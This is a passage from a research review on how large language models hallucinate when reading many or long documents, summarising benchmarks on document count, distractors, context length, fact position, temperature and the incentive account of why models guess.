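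The published figures count a partial match as correct, which lowers the hallucination rates. Counting it as an error would change the scores by less than five points for news but by up to about 30 for conversations, where insights are less tied to names and numbers and so harder to match. The 75% is therefore lenient on partial matches but also counts many harmless points as hallucinations, so it is very little help in judging how often a model misstates a conversation.

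### Absent subtopics and the order of points

For 250 sets, Belem and colleagues also asked about a subtopic that fitted the general theme but that none of the documents discussed. The prompt told the models to write "No insights found" in such cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so 71% of the time on news, the best result. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary instead 79% of the time on conversations, and GPT-4o wrote one in up to 44% of cases. These percentages are shares of requests, so they can't be compared with the shares of points above.

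Models abstained much less often as the number of documents grew, especially with conversations, although Llama 3.1's abstention rate fell by less than eight points. This is the study's clearest evidence that more documents can lead to more unsupported text. The correct number of insights is zero whatever the size of the set, which avoids the problem with the main hallucination rate. However, the ten-document sets were almost five times as long as the two-document ones, so the result does not separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of length.

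Later points in a summary were less likely to be correct than earlier ones, regardless of the model or the number of documents. The first three points were an exception, because models often opened with a broad statement that matched no insight. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to end with one or two general lessons. Keeping only the first five points of each two-document summary raised the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of points that are correct, by up to 2.5 points. But it also removed correct material, and GPT-4o's recall on news fell by 4.7 points. Longer lists seem to contain a larger share of errors, an effect of output length that could also occur with a single document.

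### Changing the number of documents but not the length

Ten documents are normally longer than two, so comparing them does not separate the effect of number from the effect of length. In a 2025 experiment, researchers separated these effects by varying the number of documents while keeping the total length and the position of the key facts constant. They used questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In MuSiQue, one of the two question sets, each question comes with 20 paragraphs, two to four of which contain the necessary facts. The rest are distractors, which are on the topic but do not help answer the question. When the researchers removed distractors, they lengthened the remaining documents to fill the space.

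With more documents, performance fell by up to 20% for most models. The next table gives F1 scores for Llama 3.1 70B on MuSiQue, with the questions grouped by input length. F1 here measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Length of the input | 2–4 documents | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 tokens | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2,000–2,500 tokens | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
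| 2,500–3,000 tokens | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Over 3,000 tokens | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The questions and input length are the same across each row, so the fall from left to right comes from dividing the text among more documents. The columns are harder to interpret because questions with longer inputs may also be harder in other ways.

Qwen2.5 and its predecessor Qwen2 scored about the same however many documents they received, which suggests that the effect depends on the model and that better training might reduce it. But Qwen2.5 72B was less accurate than Llama 3.3 70B when the researchers supplied only the documents with the necessary facts. It scored 0.45 and 0.51 on the two question sets, while Llama scored 0.54 and 0.61.

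This experiment measured whether answers were right. The prompt let models declare a question unanswerable, but doing so lost as many marks as inventing an answer. The score could therefore fall by 20% with a much smaller rise in hallucination, or none.

A test on newer models also suggests that the number of items is a problem separate from length. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 2 and 2,000 short entries and asked for an exact total, such as the number of positive reviews in a list of film reviews. They used only entries that every model had judged correctly when shown one at a time. Success rates declined slowly at first, dropped noticeably above 200 entries, and were below 20% for every model at 2,000.

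Chen's team then added irrelevant sentences to each entry, raising the average entry length from 136 tokens to 326. For a given number of entries, the success rate hardly changed. Across all the tests, success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of entries and −0.37 with total length. When the team held the number of entries fixed, the correlation with length was close to zero. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that length does reduce accuracy in other settings, so this result may be specific to short entries that the model has to process one by one.

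Some of the decline occurs because an exact total normally requires every entry to be judged correctly, so small error rates compound over a long list, as they do over the claims in a long answer. A model that judged 99.9% of entries correctly, with independent errors, would get all 2,000 right only 14% of the time. Compounding does not seem to explain the whole decline. When Grok 4 Fast had to list its judgement of each entry, the runs in which it made mistakes contained 117 wrong judgements on average, or at least 6% of the entries, though it had judged all the entries correctly in isolation. Models also sometimes judged every entry correctly and still gave the wrong total.

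This kind of error matters for reports on many documents. The statement "34 of the 50 reviews were favourable" looks precise, but if the true number is 31, it is a hallucination that readers cannot detect by checking any single review. Models also seldom warned that a list was too long for them. In the version with separate judgements, Chen and colleagues found 171 outputs that omitted entries, and only 27 of these suggested working in batches.

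### Distractors on the same topic

Irrelevant documents are the simplest explanation for these losses. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a test in which the model had every passage it needed. Adding one distractor reduced answer quality by 13.5% for questions that required three passages and by 14.4% for those that required four. A second distractor reduced it further.

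More recent models appear less sensitive. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, used 270 questions, each of which one long document could answer. They supplied that document alone, with two or four other documents on a similar topic, or with two or four documents chosen at random. The added documents had between 10 and 40 pages. An LLM judge marked the answers, with these results:

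| Model | Source alone | With 2 similar | With 2 random | With 4 similar | With 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

GPT-5 mini lost 5.6 percentage points with four similar documents and 1.5 with four random ones. Grok 4.3 lost 6.2 and 3.7 points, respectively. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost about two points or less in every condition and did slightly better with four similar documents than with four random ones. For GPT-5 mini, the difference between similar and random documents was statistically significant with both set sizes pooled.

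These differences are small enough for minor design flaws to matter. Luo and colleagues ran each condition once. They matched the two kinds of distractor by page count, but the sets with similar documents contained more text (with two distractors, a median of about 278,000 characters versus 251,000). Some of the apparent effect of topic could therefore be due to length. The judge also marked refusals as wrong, so the lost points include both false answers and refusals.

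Random documents do not have a consistent effect either. In the study that held length fixed, the researchers also replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia paragraphs. As the number of documents rose, the larger models did better on MuSiQue but worse on the other question set. Distractors probably explain part of the loss from adding documents, but for current models a handful of them seems to lower accuracy by a few points at most when the answer is in one place.

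### Repeated facts and facts in several places

Documents on one subject often repeat each other, but there is only weak evidence that this leads models to write redundant or distorted points. When Belem and colleagues used automatic methods to delete repeated points from two-document summaries, the average F1 score rose or fell by little more than one point. Either repetition was a minor source of error or the methods failed to recognise it. The errors on shared insights show that the models had more trouble identifying which facts were repeated. That task requires comparing documents, whereas an ordinary summary can take its points from one document at a time.

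A benchmark of workplace questions gives a better idea of how much difficulty comes from connecting documents. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (Ding, Ai and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,573 questions about 30 artificial company projects, each with its own chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and proposed code changes. A typical question asks which of an employee's promises are still open on a given date. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the questions under four conditions. The F1 score for its lists falls when it omits an item or includes a wrong one.

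| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whatever it found with its own searches | 31.4 |
| The project's full history up to that date | 52.9 |
| Only the records needed for the answer | 66.9 |
| Those records and the status of each item, already worked out | 78.1 |

The model scored 21.5 points higher with the full history than with its own searches, which found only about half of the necessary records. More documents helped in this case, even though only about 2.5% of the records in the full history were relevant to a given question. Removing the irrelevant records added another 14 points.

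The last step, worth 11 points, keeps the documents the same and measures how often the model had all the right records but failed to work out what they implied together. In one example, an employee had promised to handle an integration and to lead an update to a data pipeline. The records showed that only the integration was finished, but GPT-5.6 Sol, given exactly the records it needed, reported both as complete. More or better documents would not prevent this type of hallucination.

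Ding and colleagues also compared the score with the number of relevant records and with the number of categories they covered, such as promises, obstacles and customer bugs. The number of relevant records had almost no correlation with the score, whether the model had the full history (0.07) or only the necessary records (0.02). The number of categories correlated negatively with the score in both cases (−0.22 and −0.19). These correlations explain only about 4% or 5% of the variation, and the projects are synthetic, so this is modest evidence that combining different kinds of information is harder than combining more of the same kind.

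### When more documents help

Adding documents helps most when the earlier ones did not contain the whole answer. In the same test that measured the harm from distractors, *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that answers improved as the model received more of the relevant passages. A model that lacks one of three necessary passages has to abstain or guess.

A search system cannot add only relevant documents, so the benefit tends to shrink as it retrieves more. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to questions about images, tests this by measuring groundedness, which is how well the retrieved sources support the answer. This is closer to a measure of hallucination than answer accuracy is. Groundedness was 8.4% higher with 15 documents than with five, then fell slightly as more were added. Answers kept getting longer and more informative, with informativeness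 rising by up to 4.2% at 25 documents.

*From Single- to Cross-Document* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 on questions about the order of events. Accuracy rose with the first additional documents, fell as the system retrieved more, and then levelled off. The best number of documents in such tests depends on how highly the search system ranks the useful ones. A short list is enough if they are near the top, since the rest are mostly distractors, but if they rank low, it may leave out a document that would have kept the model from guessing.

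## Longer material and the position of facts

In the largest published test of question answering over long inputs, most models invented answers more often when the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. The increase ranged from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points, depending on the model. The position of a fact within the input mattered a lot in early models but matters much less in recent large models, at least for simple questions.

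### Documents built from known facts

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, introduced RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), a test that starts with the answers and generates documents from them. A program first fills a database with invented people, properties, dates and amounts. It then inserts these facts into templates to produce leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The three document types share lists of names, so the agent who closes a lease can also appear in a field report and an evaluation.

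No language model writes the documents or marks the answers. A program compares each answer with the database, which avoids the judge errors described earlier. There are three types of question:

- Single-document questions ask for something in one document, such as the monthly rent in a lease, or the length of the lease when the text gives only its start and end dates.
- Aggregation questions need several documents. One might ask how many leases a landlord has, or what the rents add up to.
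- Absent-fact questions ask about a person or company that appears nowhere, or about an optional detail, such as a pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct answer is "Unknown" or "N/A".

Roig calls the error rate on absent-fact questions the fabrication rate, so it is a share of the unanswerable questions only.

### Fabrication rates up to 200,000 tokens

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran a larger version of the test on 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Every model answered the questions at 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000. Roig used four temperatures (settings for randomness in the output) and ran each configuration eight times.

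The lowest fabrication rate of any model was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. The median model at 32,000 tokens invented an answer to about a quarter of the absent-fact questions. This table gives the rates for some of the models, with the median for the 11 that Roig tested at every length:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
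| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Median of the 11 models | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |

These are best cases, because each figure comes from whichever temperature and hardware gave that model its lowest rate.

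GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next had the same fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens, so a test at that length would not have shown which was safe to use at 200,000. GLM 4.6 also got much worse at finding facts that were present. Its accuracy on single-document questions fell from 95% to 58%, which looks more like a general breakdown than a specific tendency to invent facts. Its fabrication rate also rose sharply in Roig's 2025 study, from 10% to 79%, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

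Longer input reduced accuracy more on aggregation questions than on single-document questions. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% on aggregation questions and from 93% to 82% on single-document questions. Roig does not count aggregation errors as hallucinations because they can come from a missed document, bad arithmetic or an output that never ends, although a wrong total is still a hallucination to a reader.

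A model could be good at finding facts and still often invent them. At a context length of 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air each answered about 90% of single-document questions correctly, but Llama's fabrication rate was 50% and GLM's was 3%.

### How much of the increase comes from length

The rise from 1.19% to 3.19% to 10.25% overstates the effect of length because the last figure comes from a different model. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at the first two lengths, but Roig could not test it at 200,000 tokens because it does not support that length. Qwen3 Next had the lowest rate at 200,000 tokens, and its own rate rose by only about three percentage points over the whole range.

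The median rate for the 11 models avoids this problem. It hardly changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then nearly doubled at the longest length. Of the 26 models tested at both shorter lengths, 19 had a higher rate at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but for most models the effect was modest.

Small differences between rates are not reliable, because they depend on which questions the test includes. Qwen3 Next had a fabrication rate of 41% at 32,000 tokens in the 2025 study and 7% in the later one. Roig attributes the difference to the small number of questions, only about 11 of which asked about absent facts. At 128,000 tokens, the same model scored 9.6% on one set of questions and 19.9% on a larger set about the same documents. Repeating each test eight times doesn't remove this variation, because every run uses the same questions. Qwen3 Next's rise from 7% to 10% could therefore be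 noise, but GLM 4.6's rise to 70% is too large to explain that way.

In the 2025 study, longer inputs also contained more documents (110, 369 and 637 at the three lengths), and the number of leases rose from 10 to 60. A question about a landlord's total rent may then require finding more leases and adding up their rents, so part of the fall in aggregation accuracy probably comes from harder questions.

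It is also unclear whether the templates make the test harder or easier than real documents would. They produce many documents with nearly the same wording, which a model might confuse more easily, but real documents are messier and often state facts less directly. Results on the templated documents were stable. Across four separately generated collections of about 128,000 tokens, Roig found that the overall accuracy of GLM 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 varied by only 1.5 points.

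Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. No one has yet reproduced the findings with a different test, and the study left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how often the system picks a token other than the most probable one. If one token is r times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is r^(1/T) times as probable at temperature T. A ratio of 2 to 1 at temperature 1 becomes 4 to 1 at 0.5, and at 0 the system always picks the most probable token. Many developers set the temperature to 0 hoping for more factual answers.

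Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 across 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations and the lowest fabrication rate in 47%. Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. That seems too strong, because if temperature made no difference, 0 would have the lowest fabrication rate of the four in only about a quarter of combinations.

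Temperature had little effect on overall accuracy, which rarely varied by more than three points between a model's best and worst temperatures. By comparison, the gap between the best and worst models at 32,000 tokens was over 70 points.

At a temperature of 0, some models given long inputs start repeating themselves and never finish. Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its responses at 128,000 tokens, compared with 2% at a temperature of 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the figures were 2.6% and 0.05%. This probably happens because a system that always picks the most probable token will keep repeating itself once repetition becomes the most probable continuation. Raising the temperature reduces the repetition but can also reduce accuracy. When Roig raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 for GLM 4.6 at 200,000 tokens in the 2025 study, the loops almost disappeared but accuracy fell from 37% to 27%.

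### Commercial models on long inputs

Tests that include closed models have found less fabrication. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated a reference work about 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, again without using a language model. Five models answered questions about extracts of different lengths. The longest extracts were about 512,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 128,000 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. No model invented an answer in 5,760 responses to questions about facts that were absent from the text.

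That result is less reassuring for the longest inputs, because the models increasingly refused to answer, which avoids fabrication but makes them less useful. Eliav also asked questions containing a false statement, such as whether a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the text gave 412,000. Sonnet 5 refused to answer 15% of these at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000. Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from 0% to 90% by 128,000 tokens, while Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only 25% at 512,000. The absence of any fabrication is more impressive at up to 64,000 tokens, where the models correctly answered 98% to 100% of questions about facts that were present.

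Eliav's fabrication rate also excludes wrong answers about facts that are in the text. When the longest extract was formatted as headings and bullet points, Sonnet 5 correctly answered 67% of questions about such facts. About three quarters of its other responses were refusals, so it gave wrong answers to roughly 8% of the questions. This estimate is based on 20 questions, each asked three times.

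At 128,000 tokens, the two Qwen models Eliav tested never fabricated an answer, while those in Roig's study did so on 8% to 44% of questions about facts absent from the text. The studies used different versions of Qwen and different kinds of questions. Eliav asked for a missing detail about something in the text, while some of Roig's questions were about people or companies that did not appear in it at all. The kind of question may matter as much as the length of the input.

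Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into text from Balzac's novels and gave it to four models at ten lengths, up to each model's limit. They scored how often the model found the facts, and how well it avoided fabrication, with 100% meaning none:

| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Facts found, all lengths | Facts found, longest | Avoided fabrication, all lengths | Avoided fabrication, longest |
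|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 99.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96.4% | 89.0% | 74.1% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7% | 68.0% | 83.2% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 86.7% | 84.0% |

Fabrication was only slightly more common at the longest input than on average. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more at finding facts than at avoiding fabrication. GPT-5 mini graded all the answers, including its own, so comparisons between models are less trustworthy than comparisons between input lengths for the same model.

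At the longest input, a prompt telling the model to admit when the text lacked the answer raised GPT-5 mini's score for avoiding fabrication from 73% to 90% but cut the share of facts it found from 89% to 72%. The other three models' scores changed much less.

### Length without distracting content

Longer inputs usually contain more irrelevant text, but length can lower accuracy even without it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* tested inputs with the necessary information at the start, the question at the end, and essays or blank spaces between them. When essays brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the information word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24%.

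Blank spaces had a smaller effect on most closed models. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of four tasks and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 11, but a Claude model lost up to 68 on multiple-choice questions. All of these models are now old, and the scores measure wrong answers of any kind, only some of which contain hallucinations. In one example, a model received a short algebra problem followed by 25,000 blank spaces. It correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not solve the problem.

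The same researchers found a simple remedy, which was to have the model copy out the relevant information and then give it only the copy and the question in a new prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of padding, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on maths problems from 36% to 67%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on a separate test with several documents. The method depends on a complete copy, which is harder to get when the facts are scattered over many documents.

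### Facts in the middle

Early long-context models used information at the beginning and end of the input better than information in between. Nelson Liu and colleagues called this "lost in the middle". They moved the one document containing the answer to different places in a list of documents and measured accuracy at each. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle.

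The gap is now much smaller. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 documents and 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the difference between the best and worst of five positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek V4 and 6.8 for the very small Qwen3 1.7B. DeepSeek V4's gap was larger in Arabic, at 6.2 points. Results varied even less by position for models that reasoned at length before answering.

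Some of these gaps could be chance, since the best and worst of five scores will nearly always differ a little. On the other hand, the test was fairly easy, because Li's team drew the 19 other documents at random, while a search system would return documents much closer to the topic. Position may matter less with a search system, however. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work that a distracting passage also loses influence when it is in a bad position, so the effects partly cancel out.

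Long summaries are harder because the model has to use the whole input. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise sets of five or ten documents, or articles divided into sections. They also used existing summaries of 100-document sets from SummHay, the synthetic collection described earlier. They scored each summary sentence against every document with MiniCheck, an entailment model, and kept the highest score. This matters because a summary can cover little of a document without being unfaithful to it.

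On four of the six datasets, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last. The pattern was weaker or different on the other two. On SummHay, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the middle documents.

Wan's team then rearranged the documents to put the most important ones first, in the middle or last. They judged importance by similarity to a reference summary. GPT-4o's summaries received these faithfulness scores:

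| Dataset | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific articles) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical articles) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (short scientific texts) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

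The table gives only limited support to the "lost in the middle" effect that Wan and colleagues see here too. The middle was the worst of the three positions for MultiNews and MultiXScience but the best for ArXiv and PubMed. The largest difference was on SummHay, where the score was 22 points higher with the important documents last than with them first. The team suggests that models focus on the end of very long inputs.

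The automatic checker limits how much these scores can show. Wan's team tested MiniCheck against human labels on eight datasets and found a balanced accuracy of 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Differences of one or two points are therefore weak evidence. A GPT-4o judge did about as well, but its accuracy changed by up to 7.8 points when the team reordered the documents, so position affects the judge as well as the summariser. *LongNovel* (2026) reports that models also become worse at detecting hallucinations in summaries of novels as the input gets longer.

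Wan's team tested several remedies with GPT-4o. Telling the model to focus on the beginning or end of the input made the summary more faithful to the documents there, but the same instruction for the middle often failed. Three more elaborate methods all did worse than the ordinary prompt:

- summarising each document separately and merging the summaries
- updating one running summary as each document arrived
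- summarising the documents in every possible order and combining the results

The running summary tended to be faithful to either the first document or the last, which replaced one position effect with another.

### The role of attention

Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. It gives every token in the input a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so the average weight falls as the input gets longer. In a simplified example, one relevant token receives 3,000 times the weight of each irrelevant token. With n irrelevant tokens, its share of the total is 3,000 / (3,000 + n), which is about 9% when n is 30,000 and 1.5% when n is 200,000. The example does not predict any particular error rate, because real models have many layers that each calculate attention in several ways, and they can learn to favour relevant tokens far more strongly.

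Dilution explains at most part of the effect. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reports another experiment that blocked attention to the padding, so that all the weight went to the information and the question. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 blocked tokens. Only the distance between the information and the question had changed. The researchers suspect that training leaves models worse at handling some positions and distances than others.

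Attention also varies with position. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises research that found extra attention weight on tokens at both ends of the input, whether or not they were relevant. The very first tokens, known as "attention sinks", can receive a lot of weight even when they mean almost nothing. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes a proposed correction that moves a dummy passage through the input and measures how much attention it gets at each position. These measurements give a baseline for how much of a real passage's weight is due to position alone.

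The evidence that low attention leads to false statements is weaker. Wan and colleagues reasoned that a model that attends weakly to the middle of its input should hallucinate more about that part, but they measured only the finished summaries, not the model's attention.

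## Sources that do not contain the answer

When the documents do not contain the answer, a model can abstain, answer from its parameters, or write something plausible but unsupported. In earlier tests, models made up material about subtopics that no document discussed and about people who appeared in none of the files. The best-known explanation is that pretraining leaves gaps in what a model can recall, and the usual grading gives no credit for admitting them. Documents that nearly answer the question may add to the problem. In a small test of models from 2024, the share of wrong answers was 3% to 25% when the documents were sufficient and 15% to 40% when they were not.

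### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. They prove that a model trained this way should make some false statements even if every text in the collection is true.

The proof links generating valid text to recognising it. Divide all the plausible texts a model could write into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. Then set a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, by labelling a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The two error rates are then related:

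generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts labelled valid and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining should keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions simply by scaling its probabilities for those texts up or down.

Both kinds of misclassification lead to generated errors. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a high probability and will sometimes write it. If the classifier rejects a valid text, the model has given that text too little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability goes to other low-probability texts, most of which are errors because there are many more possible errors than valid texts.

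For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday but has to name a date, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364 because there are 364 wrong dates. Every date's probability falls just below that, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one, for a misclassification rate of 50%. The formula then gives a generation error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, the same rate as random guessing.

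Kalai and colleagues derive another bound for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. It uses the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. The error rate on such facts is very likely to be at least:

singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the middle two terms total about two percentage points, so the bound is about 18% minus δ. With more data, the bound approaches 20%, the figure Kalai and colleagues use as their example.

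The number of facts that appear only once in a large sample indicates how many do not appear at all. If many birthdays appear only once, many others are probably missing, and a model can only guess those. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model's output would look nothing like its training text, so δ would be large.

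### How grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods. This stage could teach it to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score abstaining below an answer with factual errors.

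A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If an answer has a probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores 0. Without a penalty, a guess with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 on average. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the grader sets L to t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, and the same guess earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 3, or −1, so abstaining is better. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Other cases work out as follows:

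| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in Nature, add experiments. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in a benchmark called SimpleQA, with and without a statement that only correct answers would earn credit:

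| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring stated | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring stated | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contained only the questions, a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Adding the scoring rule to the prompt made GPT-5-mini answer nearly every question. Its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly.

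In another experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice and abstained if they judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered accuracy for all four models (GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But when the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty and the score included that penalty, the method raised all four models' scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

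Stating the penalty for errors made the models abstain more, but they still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative average scores when they answered once in the ordinary way. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, attribute hallucination to the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. They argue that a transformer can only continue text and that its probabilities reflect patterns of wording, not knowledge or ignorance, so changing the rewards might alter how often a model guesses but could not teach it when to abstain. As evidence, they cite their Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if a claim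 fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

But "I don't know" is also a continuation of text, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it, though they doubt that it can do so at the right times. The GPT-5-mini results suggest that it can, at least to a useful degree. The oracle shows that an external check works when someone has already compiled the relevant facts, but incentives may also matter. Kalai and colleagues' proof also does not depend on transformers, and they regard hallucination as inevitable only for pretrained models without further training. Their counterexample is a program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, does arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

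*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that formal limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, and that grading then raises it. This seems more plausible than an explanation based only on limits and data or only on grading.

How much each cause contributes is less clear. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but do not separate their effects empirically. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but encourage guessing. The SimpleQA experiments changed only prompts, answering methods and scoring. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess.

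### What carries over to supplied documents

The singleton bound applies to facts that a model has to recall, so it does not cover facts in the documents. Even if the price of Arden's 36 buses appears in only one table anywhere, a model with that table in its context window can copy it.

The bound becomes relevant again when the documents leave something out and the model answers from its parameters instead. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives town meeting notes as an example of a source whose facts may appear only once in the training data. A company's private records would normally not appear there at all. The parameters therefore often cannot fill gaps in specialised or private collections.

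A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy either. The same article notes that books and papers tend to be mentioned in many places, yet models have often invented references to them. It suggests that a neural network may store such details less reliably than a database would.

The link between generating and classifying also applies to prompts, which can include documents. A model that cannot distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones should therefore produce some unsupported ones. However, the formula assumes that the model's probabilities match those of its training text, and later training can break that match. The theorem therefore helps explain why current chatbots that read documents make errors, but it cannot predict how often they do.

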